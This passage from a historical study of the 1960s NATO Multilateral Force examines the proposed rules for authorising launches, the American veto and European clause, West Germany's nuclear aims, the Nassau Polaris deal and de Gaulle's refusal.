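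A trial of this kind also could not settle who would authorise firing. On 1 July 1964, which Cumplido Muñoz gives as the official start of the mixed crew's service, Lord Kennet asked in the House of Lords whether the government agreed with an American adviser's claim about mixed crews. The adviser had said that all the allied naval experts who had studied the problem thought such crews could run efficient and happy ships, given "skilful training and good motivation". Kennet also asked whether the government would publish the studies.

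Earl Jellicoe, answering for the government, would not release official studies, but he accepted that a mixed-manned surface force could be made to work. He said the real question was whether it was necessary and what form it should take. Hansard records that Kennet then asked whether the Paris group was still discussing only mixed manning or had begun to consider who would have the power to fire. Jellicoe replied only that he thought all aspects of the force were under study.

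The Labour government that took office in October held a similar view. In talks with McNamara, Foreign Secretary Patrick Gordon Walker said the working group had found even mixed-manned bombers feasible. According to a U.S. State Department record, Defence Secretary Denis Healey replied that the real aim was to produce a control system.

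## Who would have decided whether the fleet fired?

Healey was right that the fleet still had no control system. According to *Report by Alessandrini on MLF Project* (1964), the Paris group's experts had by June 1964 found no technical obstacle they thought insurmountable. Alessandrini, Italy's ambassador to NATO and delegate in the group, told Rome that everything now depended on political decisions. The hardest was the rule for firing, which had to settle who could stop a launch and who could force one over others' objections.

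### The rules under discussion

The United States' opening position was that the fleet could fire only if every member agreed. According to the State Department record, Kennedy approved negotiating instructions in February 1963 that included a firm defense of this rule, and he revised the text so that it would not imply more flexibility later. Unanimity is easier to understand as a veto for every member, though Merchant had described it to Kennedy at an earlier meeting as everyone giving up the veto together. West Germany or Belgium could have stopped a launch, but neither could have brought one about unless all the others agreed.

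Later that year the Americans gave their partners a paper called "Basic Elements", which is attached to a dispatch to Italy's foreign minister, Alessandrini (1963), *Report from Alessandrini to Saragat concerning the Development of NATO MLF*. The Americans offered two ways to approve a launch: a unanimous vote, or a favourable vote by a group that had to include the United States and any other countries named in the charter. The members would review the formula once they had some experience of it. Under the second option, the United States and each named ally could stop a launch, and together they could fire over the objections of the rest. A looser version would require American consent and a majority of the other members, so that only the United States could stop a launch by itself.

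The British proposal of late 1964 moved back towards unanimity. Under the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964), the United States, Britain and, if it joined, France would each have a veto over firing and over any change to the control system. Any other country in the jointly crewed element could also have a veto if it wanted one. In Washington that December, Healey counted at least three vetoes: one for the United States, one for Britain, and one for the non-nuclear members, who could decide among themselves how to use it. He added that the Germans might need their own for the sake of equality. The British also wanted to prevent NATO members outside the force from blocking its use. Otherwise France might have been able to veto firing without contributing to the force.

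German negotiators suggested weighting votes by financial contribution. They told the Italians that the United States, West Germany and Italy could pay enough to hold most of the votes between them. The Paris group eventually worked out cost shares of 35 per cent each for the United States and West Germany, 15 for Italy, 10 for Britain and 5 for the Netherlands. If votes had matched these shares and a simple majority could order a launch, West Germany, Italy and Britain could have fired over American objections with 60 per cent. To prevent this, the United States would have needed a separate veto or a higher threshold. A two-thirds threshold would have let it block a launch, but West Germany, with an equal share, could have done the same. Together, the two would have had 70 per cent, enough to fire even if the other three objected.

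Bowie's 1960 plan gave the Supreme Commander advance permission to fire after a large nuclear attack, and no government could have stopped him unless it had withdrawn its permission beforehand. By 1964 little of this idea was left. Under the British proposal, the governing authority would approve the commander's targets in advance but would itself decide whether to release the weapons to him. Rusk suggested to the British that the force might pass to the Supreme Commander only when the order to fire was given, which would have left him no discretion over whether to use it.

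| Rule | Who could stop a launch | Who could bring one about |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any member | Only all the members together |
| American consent plus named allies | The United States or any named ally | The United States and the named allies |
| American consent plus a majority | The United States, or enough allies refusing together | The United States with a majority |
| Votes weighted by contribution | Members with enough votes to deny the threshold | The largest payers together |
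| Advance delegation | Nobody, once the agreed conditions existed | The commander |

No ally could have forced a launch alone under any of these rules. Only delegation, or weighted voting without a separate American veto, would have let the fleet fire without the President's consent at the time of launch. The other rules would therefore have done little for an ally that feared American hesitation.

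### A toy example

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that seven governments, including the United States, own the fleet, and that in a crisis each would consent to firing with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the President alone decides, the chance that the fleet can fire is 0.90. If all seven must agree, it is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If the rule is American consent plus at least four of the other six, the chance is about 0.89, which is 0.9 for the Americans multiplied by about 0.984 for four or more of the others.

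| Rule | Chance that the fleet can fire | Chance that it can fire although one particular ally has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.48 | 0 |
| American consent plus four of the other six | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| American decision alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Requiring both American consent and a majority vote barely reduces the chance of firing, but it gives an individual ally very little protection, because the others can still overrule its refusal 83 times in 100.

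Suppose the members give this ally a veto and leave the rest of the rule unchanged. Its risk of being overruled falls from 0.83 to zero, but the chance that the fleet can fire also falls, from 0.89 to 0.80. A veto for a second ally lowers that chance to 0.73, and vetoes for all six return it to 0.48. Each new veto protects its holder but makes the threat to fire a little less believable, even in crises where the holder wants the missiles used.

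Allied governments would be unlikely to decide independently. They would see much of the same intelligence and might suffer the same attack, so they would tend to consent or refuse together, which makes unanimity more likely. Suppose that in half of all crises the case for firing is so clear that everyone consents, and that in the other half each government independently consents with probability 0.8. Each government's average probability of consent is still 0.9, but the chance of unanimity rises from 0.48 to about 0.60.

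Other features of a real crisis would work against unanimity. One government's refusal might make it easier for another to refuse. Soviet leaders could threaten whichever member looked most nervous, since they would need to frighten only one. A government that knew its own cities would suffer the first retaliation might be much less likely to consent than the rest.

The example also covers only the fleet. Kustnetsov (2004), in *The Multilateral Force debates*, notes that the United States would still have had 95 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons, and the President could have used those without the fleet owners' agreement. A divided vote among the owners might therefore have done little to embolden Moscow. But that would not have reassured an ally that worried about what the President himself would do.

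### What the Italians, Germans and Dutch wanted

In April 1964, Italy's NATO delegation argued that the force would not be credible if every member had to agree before it fired (*Briefing by Permanent Representative to NATO, 'Multilateral Force Project'*, 1964, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The Germans had already mentioned the possibility of leaving the decision to a small group of members. Several delegations had liked this idea because they assumed the group would act under guidelines that every member had approved.

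The Italians took the idea much further. They proposed a Control Committee that would decide on firing, study strategic planning and write the guidelines itself. On the toy figures, a committee of three that acted unanimously could fire with probability 0.73, well above 0.48. But members outside the committee were hostile, because they would have lost their vetoes and much of their influence over the plans. The Americans did not support Italy either, because they wanted as many countries as possible in the force. The proposal was also awkward for Italy because it resembled a directorate of large powers, which Italy opposed elsewhere in NATO.

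By June Alessandrini was preparing fallback positions. If Italy paid at least about 10 per cent of the cost, he favoured weighted votes over a veto, because he wanted influence over planning and a share of the senior posts, and he expected these to depend on how much each country paid. If Italy paid little more than a symbolic sum, he thought unanimity would be the least bad rule. He also insisted that money should be the only ground for privilege, since the British might otherwise claim a special position as a nuclear power. His bargaining position had meanwhile weakened, because the Americans had let him see, in confidence, that Washington no longer considered Italy's participation indispensable.

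West Germany was more willing than Italy to leave the formula open. Alessandrini found his German colleague ready to make concessions on some points as long as the talks moved forward. He thought the Germans expected to buy a leading position beside the Americans however the force was organised. Kustnetsov reports that the Germans did fear the voting rules would give other European members a veto over the use of nuclear weapons on German territory. They objected less to an American veto, and at the end of April 1963 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote to Kennedy accepting that the fleet would fire only with American consent.

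The Dutch never expected to share the final decision. In February 1963 their prime minister, Jan de Quay, told NATO's secretary general that the Netherlands would gladly support a NATO nuclear force, but he did not think the Americans would give up control. This account comes from the cabinet minutes of 1962 to 1966, which a Dutch historian summarised in the Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*. In mid-1963 the foreign minister, Joseph Luns, reported on his talks in Washington, where Rusk seems to have made clear that the President would keep the power to use the weapons.

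Dutch ministers cared more about who would belong to the force and about keeping the Americans in it. One minister, Marga Klompé, objected that it would simply give the Germans access to nuclear weapons. The defence minister, Simon Visser, thought it better to bring Germany in than to let it follow the French example. Luns was determined to obstruct any purely continental force and wanted the allies to handle the plan inside NATO. For a government with these fears, American control was an advantage. The next defence minister, Piet de Jong, called the fleet "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", mainly because it would take money from conventional forces.

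In November 1963 the Dutch cabinet agreed to join the Paris talks without committing to join the force, and it never took a final position on membership. Its delegates did oppose Italy's proposed Control Committee, which would have excluded the Netherlands.

### The American veto and the European clause

President Johnson set out the American position on 17 December 1964 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964), guidelines he issued as he stopped pressing the allies for an agreement. Under paragraph 5, any charter "must provide for United States' consent to the firing of the nuclear weapons". Under the European clause, the United States would recognise a new situation if major European nations "some day achieve full political unity", with a central authority able to decide on nuclear use, and "reconsideration of various provisions of the charter would be appropriate".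 Any revision would still require "the unanimous approval of the members".

Johnson insisted on American consent to a launch but not on unanimity, so his negotiators could still have accepted several of the voting rules. Removing the American veto would have meant changing the charter, which required the agreement of the United States and every other member, however small. The Americans promised only to reconsider the veto, and only after Western Europe had united under a single government, which nobody expected soon.

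American officials had sometimes sounded more willing to share control. According to Time's *NATO Facts Without Flowers*, George Ball, the State Department's leading advocate of the fleet, said publicly that the United States would keep its veto at first but that some kind of executive body would ultimately control the ships. But a week before Johnson signed his guidelines, British Prime Minister Harold Wilson told him that the agreement needed language saying "now and forever" about American consent, according to the State Department record. Wilson had already assured the Soviet government that the force would put German fingers on the safety catch, not the trigger. A legal veto alone would have depended on the crew obeying it, and Healey asked whether there should also be a physical one, using permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right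 code.

Italy had been the clause's most active sponsor. In September 1963 officials at its foreign ministry drafted a version that provided for negotiations to adapt the charter as Europe moved towards political unity (*Note by MAE DAP on European Provision in MLF*, 1963, Wilson Center Digital Archive). They thought this would stress the European purpose of the force and show that the fleet need not divide the continent. They also thought it would keep open the possibility of a united Europe and give France an alternative to its own bomb that it might one day accept without loss of prestige. They hoped, too, that it would help get the force through parliament, since Italian voters liked European solutions.

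The same officials admitted that the clause would have more psychological than practical value, because the United States would promise only to consider changes. They were willing to make the wording as harmless as possible, as long as it preserved the principle. They expected a united Europe's relationship with Washington to be much like Britain's at the time, with the European weapons still tied into the alliance's strategy.

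Alessandrini reported that the West German government had a more immediate use for the clause, as an argument to put to its parliament. He also reported that it asked for wording that linked European unity to solving the German problem, meaning the country's division. But the clause's supporters disagreed about where it should lead. An American paper of February 1965, held by the National Security Archive (1965), described the governing Christian Democrats as divided over the eventual place of the United States in the force. Those who wanted the Americans to leave the force one day needed a European clause, but it was bound to worry those who had joined to keep the Americans in Europe.

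Some governments disliked the clause for the same reason that the Italians liked it. Alessandrini described the British as openly hostile and thought they feared a process that would end the control they shared with the United States over the West's strategic weapons. He admitted that some of their arguments had merit. In their own proposal that autumn, the British accepted that the European members might later cast a single vote. But they also wanted a ban on passing ownership or control of nuclear weapons to any group of non-nuclear countries, which would have ruled out a European successor without a nuclear member. The Dutch, who opposed a continental force, offered their own wording for the clause. Alessandrini called it unacceptable and suspected that the British were involved in it. The clause later complicated the negotiations over a non-proliferation treaty.

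### What the allies would have paid for

Critics of the American veto said that the allies would be paying for something they already had. NATO territory was already protected by missiles that only the President could fire, and the fleet would add 200 more that he could refuse to fire. The fleet's defenders sometimes accepted this description. On the day Johnson signed his guidelines, Jo Grimond, the leader of Britain's Liberal Party, told the House of Commons that the proposed Atlantic force would be essentially a prolongation of the American defence system, because all of it would be under the American veto. He did not object to this (Hansard, 1964). The State Department's historians later wrote that policymakers had seen the MLF as a way to consolidate Europe's defence without giving up control of strategic weapons.

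Kennedy was unmoved by the complaint. According to the State Department, he told his advisers that giving up the veto would in effect admit that European interests differed from American ones, and he did not see why Europeans should trust each other more than they trusted the United States. This was a fair response to an ally that wanted unanimity, which would have had to rely on six or seven governments being willing to fire instead of one. It was a weaker response to an ally that wanted a separate means of acting when the United States would not.

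Supporters of the fleet replied that other decisions mattered besides the order to fire. In March 1963 Gerard Smith, who had toured Europe with Merchant, dictated a list of benefits for use with the press, preserved as Smith (1963), *Dictabelt from Mr Smith*. He said members could settle production, deployment and targeting by less than unanimity, and might later reconsider the unanimity rule. Europeans would learn how to operate a strategic missile system and gain prestige from owning part of one. Smith also thought a shared fleet would increase America's moral responsibility to retaliate if another member was attacked, but warned that this argument needed care because it could imply that the existing guarantee was weak.

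He argued that the American veto also insured the Europeans against American withdrawal, because renouncing it would set off moves to push the Americans out of Europe. This argument suited the Dutch and many Germans better than those who hoped for a European deterrent.

Healey made a similar case for his own government's plan. He told Johnson that the Germans would get practical equality with Britain in control, a part in targeting and strategic doctrine, and some physical ownership of the weapons. Targeting was probably the most valuable of these, since an ally that helped choose the targets could influence, before any crisis began, what would happen to its own region. The British plan would have let the governing authority approve the commander's targets and plans, but each government's influence would still have depended on how that body voted.

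The gain in custody was less certain. In "Basic Elements" the Americans offered to transfer missiles and warheads to the force and give it operational control of them, under arrangements that would protect the warhead designs and prevent unauthorised firing. The later plan for an American officer to keep the codes on each ship would have taken back part of that control. If the force broke up, each country would recover whatever it had supplied, so the United States would get its warheads back.

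A share in planning was therefore the best answer to the critics, but it was a weak reason to buy ships, because the allies could discuss targets and strategy without owning any missiles. The German Social Democrats, then in opposition, already leaned towards that arrangement.

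## What did West Germany want from the force?

West Germany wanted the fleet more than any other European government did, and was ready to pay 35 to 40 per cent of its cost. This was partly because of a promise Adenauer made in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons in West Germany. The promise left open other ways of getting them, and for the next 15 years the country's allies argued about whether it intended to use one.

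### The promise of 1954

In the autumn of 1954 nine Western governments met in London to settle the terms on which West Germany could rearm and join NATO. Adenauer declared there that his country would not manufacture atomic, chemical or biological weapons "in its territory". The text appears in German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954). According to the introduction, West Germany also renounced the development and use of atomic weapons, but the declaration covers only manufacture.

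Adenauer made a similar promise about long-range missiles, large warships and strategic bombers. The treaty's members could release him from this promise by a two-thirds vote if NATO's Supreme Commander supported it, but the treaty had no such procedure for atomic weapons. Its definition of an atomic weapon included parts made specially for one but exempted anything used for civilian purposes or scientific research, so West Germany could build reactors and train nuclear physicists.

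Taken literally, the words also left it free to make nuclear weapons in another country or get them from an ally. In 1966 British officials tried to find out where the phrase "in its territory" came from. According to the UK Foreign Office's *German Chancellor's Undertaking Not to Manufacture Atomic, Chemical, or Biological Weapons* (1966), Adenauer's spoken offer to the conference contained no such limit. A working group added it during drafting and seems to have kept no record of why. The officials suspected that the drafters had carried over an idea from the treaty for a common European army, which the French parliament had just rejected. That treaty restricted arms production in "strategically exposed" areas, and all of West Germany counted as one.

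The Foreign Office doubted that anyone at the conference had meant to leave a loophole. It added that West Germany could not simply import nuclear weapons, because NATO commanded its combat forces and decided unanimously how to arm them. This was a good answer to the fear that Bonn might buy a national arsenal, but a weaker one to the possibility of a joint project, since the partners might have persuaded the other allies to accept it.

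Inspection was also limited. In November 1954 a British MP, Woodrow Wyatt, complained that the new agreements did not specifically limit West German stocks of atomic weapons. The foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that the existing provisions were adequate (Hansard, 1954). As of December 1968, according to Hansard (1968), the European agency responsible for checking the promise was carrying out no controls on atomic weapons, although international inspectors did cover West Germany's civil nuclear plants.

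Eden told parliament that nobody had pressed Adenauer and that his declaration was "a voluntary act" (Hansard, 1954). The historian Schrafstetter, in *The Long Shadow of the Past*, instead says the Western allies demanded it before they would let West Germany rearm. Adenauer may well have chosen the moment and the wording, but he knew that he was unlikely to get an army without some such promise. In his memoirs, published more than ten years later, he recalled the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, telling him at the conference that the promise would hold only as long as circumstances stayed the same. This is Adenauer's own account, but it shows how he wanted people to understand the commitment.

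Schrafstetter gives several reasons why Bonn came to value the options it had kept. The possibility of a West German bomb seemed useful in bargaining with the Soviet Union over reunification. Adenauer also wanted equality with Britain and France, whose nuclear weapons programmes made West Germany look like a lesser member of the alliance. His government wanted influence over any nuclear war, which would probably be fought on German soil. A jointly owned fleet could help with equality and influence, but for bargaining with Moscow, Bonn only had to avoid ruling out a bomb for good.

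### The talks with France and Italy

France was the first to test the limits of West Germany's promise not to build nuclear weapons on its own soil. In early 1957, about a year before NATO agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe, France secretly offered to develop and produce nuclear warheads jointly with West Germany. This would have been legal if the warheads were built elsewhere. Krieger (1995), in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question*, thinks the offer might have led to a European nuclear force under French leadership. He believes much of the leadership in both countries saw such a force as a possible answer if American protection weakened.

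Italy soon joined the cooperation. In April 1958 the three defence ministers agreed to share the cost of a French uranium enrichment plant, with France and West Germany paying 45 per cent each and Italy 10. De Gaulle returned to power in June and abruptly ended the work, according to Schwarz (1989) in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*. That October he decided to build a French nuclear force.

In the spring of 1958, West Germany's defence ministry was arranging both to share American nuclear weapons and to help pay for a plant that could supply French ones. In March the West German parliament, the Bundestag, agreed to equip the army with launchers for American warheads under the dual-key arrangement. Strauss, the defence minister, went to Washington the next month to order the first launchers.

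The talks with France and Italy are the best evidence that West German leaders were interested in more than a say in nuclear policy. But the project depended on France, which made the offer and then withdrew it, so the episode does not show whether American pressure could have made Bonn abandon the project. Nor does it show that Bonn wanted a bomb entirely of its own, since the work would have been joint and mostly done in France.

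Historians long treated Strauss as the main figure in these decisions. He was convinced that West Germany somehow had to keep up with other countries in nuclear weapons. Schwarz, who also wrote a biography of Adenauer, argues that the chancellor was central to every decision and much better informed than his critics believed. Adenauer had sounded ignorant in April 1957, when he called tactical nuclear weapons simply a further development of artillery. Schwarz also doubts that Adenauer had a single nuclear policy. He thinks there were many, depending on whether the issue was disarmament talks, Berlin, the army's equipment or relations with France.

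### Atlanticists, Gaullists and Social Democrats

Adenauer's nuclear plans were unpopular at home. In May 1957 he told his party's executive that 67 per cent of West Germans opposed equipping the army with nuclear weapons, and he feared the issue would spoil his election campaign. He still won an absolute majority that September. When the Bundestag debated the launchers the following March, the Social Democrats, the main opposition party, attacked him bitterly. Helmut Schmidt, a future chancellor, compared the decision to the Enabling Law of 1933, which had given Hitler dictatorial powers.

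The Social Democrats and the trade unions backed a mass protest movement against nuclear weapons, hoping it would win them a state election in North Rhine-Westphalia in July 1958. They lost badly and withdrew their support. By the time the fleet was under discussion, the movement had shrunk to annual Easter marches, and it said little about the Multilateral Force. The Social Democrats had by then accepted NATO and, as the talks on the fleet went on, leaned towards a share in planning. The sharper disagreement over the fleet was now among the governing Christian Democrats.

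The Atlanticists among them put the tie to Washington first. Their leading figures were Ludwig Erhard, who succeeded Adenauer as chancellor in October 1963, the foreign minister Gerhard Schröder, and Kai-Uwe von Hassel, who replaced Strauss at the defence ministry. Schrafstetter writes that most of the government was eager for the force and that Erhard staked his prestige on it. Hughes told Rostow that the force would give West Germany a strong additional bond with the United States, as well as a part in deciding when and where some strategic weapons would be used.

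An American veto was no great obstacle for people who mainly wanted that bond. Von Hassel accepted it for the fleet's early years, though he seems to have hoped that the members would later replace it with majority voting.

The Gaullists thought that Bonn should look to France because they doubted that the Americans would always put Europe's interests first. Strauss was the most prominent of them, and Adenauer moved towards them late in his career. In January 1963 Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with France, and the Americans offered him the fleet the same month. For a while he tried to have both, and in April he accepted the American veto.

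The test ban treaty of August 1963 pushed the two camps further apart. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground, and invited other countries to sign. Schröder welcomed the treaty, but Adenauer strongly opposed it. He complained that the Americans had not consulted him, and he did not want to confirm the promise of 1954 in a treaty with Moscow. He also feared that East Germany's signature would amount to recognition of a second German state. Strauss compared the treaty to the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France had given way to Hitler. The Gaullists took it as proof that Washington would settle with the Soviet Union without consulting the Germans. As French pressure on Bonn grew in 1964, they became more reluctant to choose the American fleet over de Gaulle.

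The Gaullists' own alternative had an obvious weakness. De Gaulle had already ended the one serious attempt at joint nuclear work and had shown no sign of wanting to give Germans a say over French weapons. A French force would also be far smaller than the American one. Yet even if they expected no French offer soon, the Gaullists could still dislike a fleet that might stand in the way of a European force later.

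Both camps resented their country's lower rank. Strauss warned that if discrimination continued, "a new kind of Führer would both promise and acquire nuclear weapons for Germany". Other leaders in Bonn gave the British ambassador, Frank Roberts, a milder warning that a demagogue might one day exploit German resentment. But Rudolf Augstein, the publisher of Der Spiegel, thought the fleet itself could lead to a national German bomb, and compared it to the German army's secret rearmament in the 1920s.

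### What the Americans feared

American leaders listened closely to warnings like Strauss's. Eisenhower had not objected to a West German bomb, on the grounds of "one main enemy at a time", but Kennedy and most of his officials worried a good deal about it. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, a collection of declassified records, shows that Kennedy returned to the subject throughout his presidency. In November 1961 he asked Adenauer directly whether he still stood by the 1954 promise.

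After investigating in July 1962, the American embassy in Bonn concluded that "there does not exist deliberate intention in Germany to embark on" a nuclear weapons programme at that time, either alone or with the French. But its report, quoted by the National Security Archive, added that some leaders had the possibility "at back of their minds" in case of dangers they could not yet foresee.

Kennedy was not reassured. In September he told Peter Thorneycroft, the British defence minister, that if Germany began a weapons programme the United States would have to reconsider its promise to keep forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'". He also told Macmillan, the British prime minister, that he opposed helping the French with their bomb because that would make the Germans more likely to want their own. A German bomb, he wrote, would "shake NATO to its foundations".

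In February 1963 von Hassel assured Kennedy that West Germany would not go on any nuclear "adventures", alone or with France. According to the archive's summary of *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler and Honorable Paul Nitze* (Kennedy, 1963), the President still doubted that Bonn would keep Adenauer's promise. In May Bundy told the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission to look for signs of French and German nuclear cooperation. A State Department intelligence report found no evidence of a secret joint programme.

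The National Intelligence Estimate of June 1963, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, likewise found "no indications" that West Germany was planning an independent nuclear capability. Its analysts were more concerned about the civil nuclear programme. If West Germany built large power reactors and plants to extract plutonium from their spent fuel, it would reach the "threshold" of a weapons capability whether or not it had decided to build weapons.

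Kennedy used these fears to argue for the fleet. He told Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that the plan was partly meant to keep West Germany from demanding its own bomb. The Soviet Union thought the fleet would have the opposite effect. Kennedy wrote to Macmillan that "if it fails, the Germans are bound to move in much more dangerous directions". He warned that they might first try a partly secret arrangement with the French and, if that did not work, a bomb of their own, "not now but in time".

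A lack of evidence could not settle an argument about what a later German government might do. Macmillan shared the worry about the distant future but preferred treaties that Germany could sign alongside many other countries without losing face. A State Department memorandum called "Dangers from a Psychotic Germany" warned that an isolated and resentful Germany might turn to the Soviet Union. Schrafstetter finds that West German politicians were only too willing to encourage such analogies, which strengthened their case for equal treatment. American alarm is therefore good evidence of why Washington proposed the fleet, but much weaker evidence of what Bonn intended.

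### Did Bonn want its own bomb?

Historians and political scientists still disagree about what West Germany wanted. Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that it pursued the bomb between 1954 and 1969 and gave it up because the United States threatened to abandon West Germany. American protection alone was not enough, he argues, because an ally in a dangerous position can never be sure that its protector will stay. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it does not.

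Gerzhoy draws on Marc Trachtenberg, whose *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats West Germany's nuclear status as central to the Cold War in Europe. In *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) finds Gerzhoy's case convincing and notes that 12 of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, so West German interest in them would not have been unusual.

Krieger, by contrast, thinks that West Germany never aimed at an independent arsenal and never could have, and that its only real chance was a force the other NATO members accepted. Hughes also thought a national bomb very unlikely. He told his superiors in 1966 that if Bonn broke its promise, its European allies, the United States and the Soviet Union would all react strongly, which would leave it less secure. He believed West Germany wanted a voice in how American strategic weapons would be used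 in its defence, and a visible role.

Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, takes a position somewhere between them. She finds that Washington made its protection credible enough to keep West Germany fairly satisfied without a bomb, although Bonn kept the option of making one. She considers Trachtenberg's book very perceptive but thinks it overstresses the German question. She also doubts how far the United States could have punished Bonn, since Washington needed to keep the West Germans from drifting towards neutrality. But Bonn had no practical way to build a bomb alone, because other powers would have reacted so strongly.

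Much of the disagreement is about what counts as wanting a bomb. There is strong evidence that Bonn wanted to keep the possibility open. In 1963 Adenauer resisted confirming his promise, and in February 1967, weeks before his death, he was still attacking the planned non-proliferation treaty. An American briefing paper from that April, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), traced all of Bonn's difficulties with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear arms permanently without some prospect of progress on reunification. Bonn seems more likely to have been protecting a bargaining chip than preparing to build a weapon.

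If wanting a bomb means working to get one, the evidence is strong only for 1957 and 1958, and only for a joint project. American agencies looked for a West German weapons programme while the fleet was under discussion and found none. Bonn also agreed to spend heavily on missiles it could not fire without American consent, which would have been an odd way to acquire a national arsenal. Someone who shared Augstein's suspicions could answer that the fleet was a first step, and that von Hassel's hope for majority voting pointed to the next one. But even with majority voting, West Germany would have needed other governments' votes, and the mixed crews were meant to stop any member from leaving with a ship.

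The evidence for American coercion is harder to judge. Kennedy clearly had the threat in mind when he spoke of hauling out, but he was speaking to a British minister, so the remark alone does not prove that Bonn heard it. West German leaders would have found the danger hard to miss anyway, because they depended on American troops and their allies had made the promise a condition of rearmament. They might have given up the idea of a bomb without being threatened.

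West Germany's behaviour after the fleet's collapse is a partial test of what it had wanted. If Bonn had mainly wanted a voice, it should have accepted another way of getting one. If it had wanted a bomb and taken the fleet as a substitute, losing the fleet should have revived its interest in a bomb. Miller reads Gerzhoy's evidence as showing that Johnson's decision to drop the fleet did renew Bonn's interest in nuclear weapons. Hughes, writing in September 1966, judged that Bonn's demand for a share in owning weapons had been fading since the spring of 1965, partly because West German ministers could now raise their concerns in the Special Committee, the temporary group of defence ministers from which the NPG grew. They could both be right, because Hughes was describing the demand for a joint force, not private thoughts about a national one.

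## Why did France refuse the force, and what did Britain offer instead?

Bowie had assumed that skilful diplomacy could bring Britain and later, perhaps, France into the joint force, but neither government wanted it. De Gaulle rejected any arrangement that put French weapons under someone else's command. The British could accept shared decisions, but they thought the ships were expensive and unnecessary, and they worried about where West Germany's part in them might lead. Both governments were also reacting to a deal Kennedy and Macmillan had made in December 1962 over a different missile.

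### The bargain at Nassau

In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile and planned to buy Skybolt, an American missile that Britain's V-bombers would launch from the air. Skybolt ran late and over budget, and in November 1962 Kennedy decided to cancel it. Britain had nothing else in development, so its nuclear force would have lost its value once the bombers could no longer get through Soviet air defences. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau from 18 to 21 December.

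The terms of Kennedy and Macmillan's agreement appear in the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*. Kennedy offered to pay half the remaining cost of developing Skybolt, then suggested Hound Dog, another air-launched missile. Macmillan turned both down and asked for Polaris. They agreed that the United States would supply the missiles without warheads and Britain would build the submarines and warheads.

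In return, Macmillan made two commitments to NATO. Under paragraph 6, the two countries could immediately assign some of their existing forces to the alliance, including British bombers, and target them according to NATO's plans. Under paragraph 7, they would use their "best endeavors" to develop a multilateral NATO nuclear force. The British submarines would be available for this force, along with at least as many American ones. But Macmillan kept an exception for cases where his government alone decided that "supreme national interests are at stake".

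The two leaders did not define "multilateral". National units with national crews would have satisfied paragraph 6, but the Americans soon used the word only for a jointly owned fleet with mixed crews. Three days after the meeting, American officials wrote in a working paper that mixed crews were theoretically possible but not desirable, apparently with the existing forces in mind (National Security Archive, 1962).

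In December 1964, ministers were still arguing about what the agreement required. Healey told the Americans that, as he read it, it called for equal American and British contributions and didn't mention mixed crews. McNamara replied that everyone had always presumed a mixed-manned fleet. According to the State Department record, Ball conceded that Britain had never agreed to join such a fleet, but insisted that it had agreed to help advance the idea. Macmillan's government had taken an even narrower view in 1963, when it claimed in Hansard's *Multilateral NATO Nuclear Force* that it had met its specific obligation by assigning the bombers and pledging the submarines.

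The Nassau agreement therefore weakened the case for British membership of the fleet. Britain would have a modern national force in return for a promise that it could interpret loosely.

### The offer to France

Kennedy offered Polaris to de Gaulle on similar terms. On 29 December he invited the French ambassador, Hervé Alphand, to lunch on his yacht in Florida and explained the offer. Alphand reported the conversation to the French foreign minister in *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville* (1962).

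Kennedy said that Britain and France could fire their missiles on their own decision if their paramount interests were threatened. The crews would be entirely British or French, would then follow only national orders, and would not need foreign radio systems. He gave Suez and Kuwait as examples. If either country acted alone and the Soviet Union threatened it with missiles, that country could decide to use Polaris against Moscow or Kiev. France could also go on building other nuclear weapons, though Kennedy doubted that it could afford both programmes.

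He was much vaguer about the joint force and did not know who would command it or decide to fire. But he thought it essential to give some European states, particularly Germany, "the impression" that they had a nuclear capability at their disposal. Alphand replied that he was sceptical because he expected the Germans and others to want their own weapons eventually. This is only Alphand's account of a private lunch, but he was writing in secret to his own minister and had little reason to exaggerate the offer's generosity.

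The same terms were much less useful to France than to Britain. The British already had warheads and could expect American help with the submarines. The French had no submarines to carry Polaris and no thermonuclear warhead to fit it, and Kennedy admitted that it was hard to say when they would have them. Time's *France* reports that when a reporter at de Gaulle's new year reception told him Kennedy was offering him the missiles, de Gaulle replied, "Are you really sure?"

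The British also tried to win him over. They had applied to join the European Economic Community, or Common Market, and France could block their entry. On 2 January 1963 the British government authorised its ambassador in Paris to say that Britain would consider nuclear cooperation with France, as Macintyre (1994) reports in *France was offered deal on Polaris to remove EEC veto*.

### De Gaulle's refusal

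De Gaulle answered at a press conference on 14 January. According to Steininger (1996), *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*, he rejected British entry into the Common Market, the multilateral force and Polaris. English extracts from the press conference appear in von Merkatz (1964), *Political union of Europe*, a collection of documents for the assembly of the Western European Union, a defence organisation.

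De Gaulle argued that a country an enemy could destroy at any moment was safe only if the enemy was certain of suffering terrible destruction in return. He thought the American guarantee had met this test only until the Soviet Union could threaten the United States, after which the defence of Europe became a secondary concern for the Americans. He thought the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had shown this, because the Americans had committed their forces to a purpose other than defending Europe. He said that nobody, and particularly nobody in America, could now tell "whether, where, when, how and to what extent" American nuclear weapons would defend Europe.

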